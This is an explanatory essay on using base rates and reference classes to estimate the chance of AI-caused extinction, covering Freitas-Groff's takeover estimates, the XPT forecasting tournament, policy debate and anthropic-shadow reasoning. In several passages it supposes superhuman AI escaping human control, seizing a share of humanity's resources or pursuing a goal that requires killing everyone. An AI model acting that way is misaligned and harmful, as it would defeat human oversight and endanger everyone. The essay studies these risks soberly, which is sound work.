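Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned this idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting. He found that railways cost on average about 45 per cent more than planners had predicted, and roads about 20 per cent more. A planner who expects a railway to cost £100 million should therefore start from £145 million, and change that figure only for a good reason. Base rates help with political questions too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the best forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it.

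The method suits railways because there are many finished ones, their costs are on record, and nobody doubts that a new railway belongs with them. In other cases forecasters face the reference class problem, which is that every event belongs to many classes with different base rates. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever left it. But Tetlock points out that a Greek exit would also have been a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement and a forced change of currency. A narrower class resembles the case more closely but has fewer members, and the narrowest class contains only the case itself.

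### Classes for an AI catastrophe

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff applied the method to superhuman AI. He looked for classes that its arrival might belong to and estimated how often members of each class caused extinction or something comparable. The table gives his figures for a fifty-year period.

| Reference class | What he measured | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
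| Newly capable species | Share of other species that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that looked threatening | Chance of human extinction, given that none has happened | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of 8 billion deaths, projected from recorded incidents | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other proposed causes of extinction | Estimated chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |

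His estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages from 0.03 to 4 per cent, depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes. He also estimated that AI would come to control between 5 and 60 per cent of humanity's resources, based partly on how much governments and corporations control now.

Some of these classes are much better than others. The figure of 58.5 per cent for consumer products is the share of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years, and a recall is far less serious than a catastrophe. The figure for AI systems comes from fitting a curve to at most a few dozen fatal incidents and extending it to 8 billion deaths. Freitas-Groff says that none of his curves passed a test of fit. He thinks the estimates based on other causes of extinction are probably too low for AI, since an AI, unlike an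 asteroid, might pursue a goal that required killing everyone.

He gives most weight to the arrival of newly capable species, but even this class allows very different answers. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out shortly after humans arrived. But humans are only one of eight species of great ape, and as far as he knows none of the other seven has driven anything to extinction. Dividing that half by eight gives 6.25 per cent for a typical great ape, and dividing it by the roughly 450 species of primate gives 0.11 per cent. The record of extinctions doesn't show whether superhuman AI belongs with humans, apes or primates. That depends on what made humans so destructive and whether AI would share it.

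Freitas-Groff concludes that concern about AI is not a Pascal's mugging, but that most of his reference classes do not support a greater than 50% chance of doom. That seems fair, but his highest estimate is about 1,700 times his lowest, so the estimate depends mostly on the choice of class.

### Eighty-one inventions and no extinction

His estimate from earlier inventions shows how to get a probability from a record with no disasters. He counts the inventions that a reasonable observer might once have feared would end humanity. None did, so the observed frequency is zero. But the frequency would also have been zero after a single harmless invention, when nobody could have been confident about the next one.

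To avoid this problem, he starts with a prior over all the rates at which threatening inventions might cause extinction. He uses the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, a common choice for someone who claims to know nothing. It has an average of 50 per cent and gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 100 per cent. After n inventions without an extinction, the average becomes

> 0.5 ÷ (n + 1)

His lowest estimate corresponds to 81 inventions, which gives 0.5 ÷ 82, or about 0.61 per cent.

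The same record is compatible with much higher rates. If each invention had carried a 5.5 per cent chance of extinction, the chance that humanity would survive all 81 would be 0.945 to the power of 81, or about 1 per cent. So if we reject only rates that would give humanity less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving all 81, we can't reject any rate below about 5.5 per cent.

The estimate also depends on how people count inventions. When Freitas-Groff groups them into broad categories, his figures correspond to a count of nine. The estimate then rises to 5 per cent, and the record can't exclude rates up to 40 per cent, although the history is the same. The prior matters too. If he had started by treating every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, the 81 inventions would have given 1 ÷ 83, or 1.2 per cent, about twice his figure.

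He suggests treating these estimates as upper limits, because the calculation leaves out everything else people know, including how hard it is to kill every human being. With no record, n is zero and the formula gives 50 per cent, but nobody would seriously have given the first steam engine an even chance of ending humanity.

### Trading rival classes

A forum post, *Formalizing the "AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous" argument*, sets out a base-rate argument that many people seem to hold without spelling it out. The argument is that the total value of what humanity consumes has tended to rise for 12,000 years, despite wars and plagues, and that extinction is unlikely because it would end this trend.

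Readers answered with other reference classes, pointing out that almost every species has died out, every other human species is gone, and past civilisations have collapsed. The person who wrote the post replied that these classes would still leave humanity perhaps a thousand or a million years. If a species typically lasts a million years, its chance of dying out in a given century is about 1 in 10,000.

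Another reader pointed out that the curve on the graph of rising consumption reaches infinity in 2047, after which its formula gives no meaningful answer. So the trend itself predicts something unprecedented within a few decades. Someone else observed that production could keep rising without any people if machines did the producing and consuming.

People call an exchange like this reference class tennis, because each side can always answer the other's reference class with another. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had a similar dispute in 2008. Hanson treated the arrival of advanced AI as the next in a series of economic transitions, after farming and industry. Yudkowsky answered that past cases are a poor guide when the underlying causes change drastically. In such cases he prefers to examine what is changing and draw rough conclusions about the direction of events, without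 numbers or dates. He later complained that people appeal to the outside view to end a conversation.

One sceptic of Yudkowsky's method asked for a list of past questions, showing what each way of reasoning would have predicted and which was right. Without such a list, nobody knows whether rough reasoning about causes does better than chance. But the evidence for base rates comes mostly from railways, school courses and elections, so it doesn't show that base rates work for events that change the world's basic causes.

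In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who worries about AI, proposed that people name the method they are using instead of saying "outside view". Somebody had told him that since nobody has ever seen AI surpass humanity, people must use the outside view to understand it. He thought this was backwards, because base rates would be far more useful if people had seen it happen many times. He also noticed that people used the phrase for extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, or dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He feared that people were trusting the other methods because of the good reputation that reference class forecasting had earned.

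One reviewer found this too absolute. People also misuse the words "truth" and "capitalism", and nobody thinks that is a reason to give them up. Another reviewer kept using "outside" for reasoning from patterns and "inside" for reasoning from mechanisms, without implying that either is better.

A third reader defended the habit of dismissing weird ideas. If a stranger hands you a flyer saying that politicians are hoarding particles that cure cancer, you can reject the claim without knowing any physics, because nearly all such claims on flyers are false. The same reader gave the example of some people who used to argue that AI had become as intelligent as an insect just as computers reached the power of an insect's brain, so AI would match humans once computers reached the power of a human brain. But the roboticist Hans Moravec had said around 1990 that machines had recently matched insects,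 and Nick Bostrom later dated the achievement to the 1970s. If people keep getting this impression from very different machines, it is poor evidence about any of them.

Both examples are sound, and both name a reference class that other people can check. Kokotajlo's request matters most when nobody has named one. A person who says that "on the outside view" AI won't kill everyone may have counted past cases, or may only find the idea strange. If the class is "strange warnings", someone still has to find out how often strange warnings from people who study the danger have been right.

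Freitas-Groff answers the complaint about tennis by arguing that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows what each conclusion depends on. In his figures, the danger looks greatest to people who think mainly of what humans did to other animals. This is useful, but it leads back to an argument about causes.

### Should governments use the numbers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no suitable reference class exists for extinction caused by AI. They say that if they announced an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for evidence. A forecaster could answer with past frequencies, a trustworthy model, or a record of good forecasts. They think all three fail in the case of AI.

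Past frequencies are an excellent guide to coin tosses and a good enough guide to car accidents. They are less reliable for something like a Greek exit from the euro, and human extinction caused by AI is much further from anything that has happened. Some argue that we can't learn from animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

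A trustworthy model can help estimate the risk of an event no one has seen, such as an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation. People have observed thousands of small impacts, and astronomers use the relation between size and frequency to estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. But progress in AI depends on inventions and political decisions, for which nobody has an equally good model.

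A record of good forecasts doesn't help much either, because scores hardly penalise people who exaggerate tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and gives it, and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1 per cent. If the true chance of some disaster is one in a million, the second forecaster overstates it by a factor of 10,000. Yet showing reliably that this forecaster is worse would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with another.

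They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They don't object to such forecasts in universities or companies, but they argue that a government has to justify limits on people's freedom to those who disagree, and can't do that with a guess. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk.

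A reader of the essay asked how its writers could be confident of that last claim if nobody can estimate the risk, and thought that policies should also be good if the risk turns out to be high. Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus defended using probabilities in policy in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), arguing that they can complement other tools, such as scenario planning, and make it possible to track who has been consistently right about AI progress.

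How much the uncertainty matters depends on the policy. Suppose again that a testing law would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, the law saves an expected 800,000 lives, and if the risk is 10 per cent, it saves 80 million. A government that would pass the law at the lower risk needn't know which figure is right. A ban on all advanced AI would cost far more, so justifying one would require a better estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest against expensive measures that rest on a survey average. But choosing not to restrict AI also relies on a judgement about the risk, even if it is unstated.

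Both have since written more about AI's effects on society. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, rather than to a new species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than its capabilities do. They also want evidence on whether AI will start to improve itself. They favour a broad set of defences, of which making AI systems pursue the right goals is only one, and consider society's resilience the most neglected. This fits their earlier advice, since a hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is useful whatever the chance of extinction.

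### The forecasting tournament

The most careful attempt to collect such estimates was the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the tournament included 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions, and 89 experts. For four months they made forecasts about dangers to humanity and tried to persuade each other. The table gives their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, as Narayanan and Kapoor report them.

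| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups mostly failed to persuade each other, even though the organisers offered money for it. The participants' written reasons contained few quantitative models and much ordinary speculation, such as that an AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

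By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the experts and the superforecasters had both underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across that question and three other tests of AI, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

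Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both had been too optimistic about green technology. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to assume that current trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the results don't show that the experts were right about extinction.

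The faster progress still matters to anyone whose low estimate depended on slow progress. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38 per cent by estimating a 10 per cent chance that very powerful AI arrives this century and a 3.8 per cent chance of extinction if it does. If recent progress raises the first figure to 50 per cent, the total becomes 1.9 per cent. Progress on mathematics problems is much weaker evidence about the second figure, which most of the disagreement about control concerns.

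Later estimates are no closer together. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying that a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years would be a reasonable number to give governments. In April 2024 he put the existential threat at more than 50 per cent, without that time limit. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for which the essay was written, expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like present methods.

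### Could anyone have seen the world end?

Another base rate, that the world has never ended, seems to require no choice of reference class. People have predicted its end many times, on religious and other grounds, and have always been wrong.

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a forum post, replies that people could only ever have observed failed predictions of doomsday, because nobody would have survived a correct one. It suggests that, for all anyone knows, doomsday preachers are good at predicting. This argument appeals to a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the observer could not have seen some outcomes.

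Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued in *Nature* in 2005 that the Earth's survival for over 4 billion years doesn't by itself show that events able to sterilise a planet are very rare. If intelligent life takes at least that long to evolve, any observers would find a long history of survival behind them, even if such events destroyed most planets within a thousand years.

In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom gave the name "anthropic shadow" to the histories that nobody could observe. In one of their examples, each period has a 50 per cent chance of a disaster, and people have a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Each period therefore has a 50 per cent chance of no disaster, a 5 per cent chance of a disaster that people survive, and a 45 per cent chance of a fatal one. Among the periods that people survive, only 5 in 55, or one in eleven, include a disaster. Survivors who count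 past disasters will usually find a rate 5.5 times lower than the true one, so it seems they should correct their estimates upwards.

### Why the two effects cancel

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) imagines a supervolcano that may erupt before each generation. Jack, who lives many generations after the first, knows how likely an eruption is to kill everyone and wants to know how often eruptions happen. Thomas argues that Jack should simply use the frequency in the geological record.

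Jack's survival affects his estimate in two ways. If he already knows that life has survived, a record with few eruptions is less reassuring than it looks, because survivors tend to have had few eruptions in their past. This effect worried Ćirković and his colleagues. But survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, because life is much more likely to last when they are.

We can compare the size of the two effects with an example. Suppose an eruption has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone, and Jack finds one eruption in eleven generations. He is choosing between a violent theory, on which an eruption comes before half of all generations, and a quiet theory, on which an eruption comes before one in eleven.

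| Evidence | Probability on the violent theory | Probability on the quiet theory | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives eleven generations | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for quiet |
| One eruption in eleven, given that life survived | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for violent |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for quiet |
| One eruption in eleven, if eruptions never killed anyone | 0.54% | 39% | 72 to 1 for quiet |

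The second row contains the anthropic shadow, which favours the violent theory. The first row outweighs it, since 281 divided by 3.9 is 72. The last row shows that Jack would have reached exactly the same odds if eruptions were harmless and he had only counted them.

Thomas explains the match with a coin and a dog. Jacob tosses a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads. His dog sometimes barks when it sees heads, but it stays silent through all of these tosses. The silence suggests few heads. Once Jacob has counted the heads, however, the dog's silence gives him no further evidence about the coin. Likewise, once Jack has counted the eruptions, the fact that none was fatal gives him no further evidence about how often they occur.

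A reader of the forum post made nearly the same objection, using a coin and a tile that changes colour. Another reader replied that people can see either colour of tile, but nobody can observe being dead. Thomas answers this reply by imagining Jill, who lives on Mars, where there are no eruptions, and has studied the whole history of the Earth. She could have found that everyone on Earth was dead. Instead she found one eruption in eleven generations and Jack alive, so she should prefer the quiet theory by 72 to 1. Jack has the same facts and knows only one thing more, that he is Jack, and it is hard to see why that should be evidence about volcanoes.

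### Nets, centenarians and revolvers

The anthropic shadow seems convincing partly because it resembles a well-known mistake. Suppose Sarah fishes in a pond with a net whose holes are six inches wide, and catches only fish longer than six inches. She would be wrong to conclude that the pond has no small fish, since her net could not have caught them. Similarly, it seems, Jack could not have found a fatal eruption in his past.

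Thomas points out that the comparison depends on where the net came from. Suppose somebody who knew the pond designed the net to catch every fish in it. Its wide holes would then be good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though Sarah still could not have caught one. In the ordinary story, the size of the holes doesn't depend on which fish are in the pond, whereas Jack's existence depends heavily on the volcano, because frequent deadly eruptions would probably have prevented it.

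The same point applies to diets. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from finding that none has died of a heart attack. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would be strong evidence for it.

Suppose a man picks one of two revolvers at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000, and the other once in 1,000. He points it at his own head, pulls the trigger and lives. He should think that he probably picked the safer one, even though he could not have observed his own death. If his survival were not evidence of this, he should be willing to use either revolver for a second round. But a person who keeps the same revolver has about a 50 per cent chance of surviving both rounds, while one who switches has about 1 chance in 1,000.

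Philosophers may resist Thomas's conclusion because eruptions affect how many people ever live. Suppose Jacob has forgotten who he is, and knows only that the world contains either 10 people or 100. Learning that he is Jacob favours the smaller world by about ten to one, since he had a better chance of being Jacob there. On some theories, such reasoning changes the probability of any event that affects the size of the population. Thomas thinks that in ordinary situations people should match their confidence to the known chances, so their confidence that a coin will land heads shouldn't depend on how many people will be created if it does. He expects this to be controversial, but the alternative makes ordinary reasoning about chance depend on guesses about future populations.

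If he is right, the Earth's long survival is good evidence against dangers that have been present all along. Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid the selection effect by using the date when the Earth formed. They reasoned that if cosmic events often destroyed whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed quite late. They concluded with 95 per cent confidence that such events happen less than once in 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas shows that simply counting the years since the Big Bang gives a stronger result, less than once in about 4.5 billion years.

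### Old dangers and new ones

The same kind of calculation works for humanity, which is about 200,000 years old. If natural causes had given it a 1 in 14,000 chance of dying out each year, it would have had about one chance in a million of lasting this long. For it to have had even a 1 per cent chance, the yearly risk could have been no higher than about 1 in 43,000, or roughly 0.23 per cent per century. The calculation covers asteroids, volcanoes and every other natural danger that has stayed much the same over that time, including any that nobody has thought of.

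Humanity's long record of survival doesn't cover a danger that was absent for most of that time. A woman who has walked to work safely for thirty years has good evidence that walking to work is safe, but not that she will be safe on the motorcycle she bought yesterday. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, so by 2026 humanity had survived 81 years with them. As with the 81 inventions, that record alone can't rule out a risk of up to about 5.5 per cent a year. The better reasons for thinking the risk of extinction from nuclear war is lower come from studying the weapons and their effects. AI systems more capable than people at everything don't yet exist, so survival so far gives almost no direct evidence about them.

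Failed prophecies of doom are evidence of how reliable such prophets are. Suppose a hundred people have announced the end of the world. If each announcement had a 10 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all hundred would fail is about 1 in 38,000. So prophets of this kind are almost certainly right less than one time in ten. But if each had a 1 per cent chance of being right, all hundred would fail about 37 per cent of the time, so we can't tell from the record whether the chance is 1 per cent or zero. The record is therefore strong evidence against anyone who is nearly certain of doom on the same grounds as the earlier prophets, but very weak evidence against someone who sees a small chance of it on different grounds.

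The forum post is therefore wrong to say that doomsday preachers may be good at their job, but it is right that their failed predictions are little reason to feel safe from a new danger. The anthropic shadow is also irrelevant to most of the alarms that critics of AI warnings cite. If the famines Ehrlich predicted had happened, for example, plenty of people would have survived to record them.

People can learn more from smaller disasters than from survival alone. Jack learns about the supervolcano from the eruptions that people survived, and because he knows what share of eruptions kill everyone, he can also work out the risk of extinction. By 2026, AI systems had caused some harm that nobody asked for, and people can count such incidents. But nobody knows what share of them, if any, would become catastrophes in more capable systems. Freitas-Groff tried to estimate something similar by fitting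 curves to recorded deaths, but none of the curves fitted.
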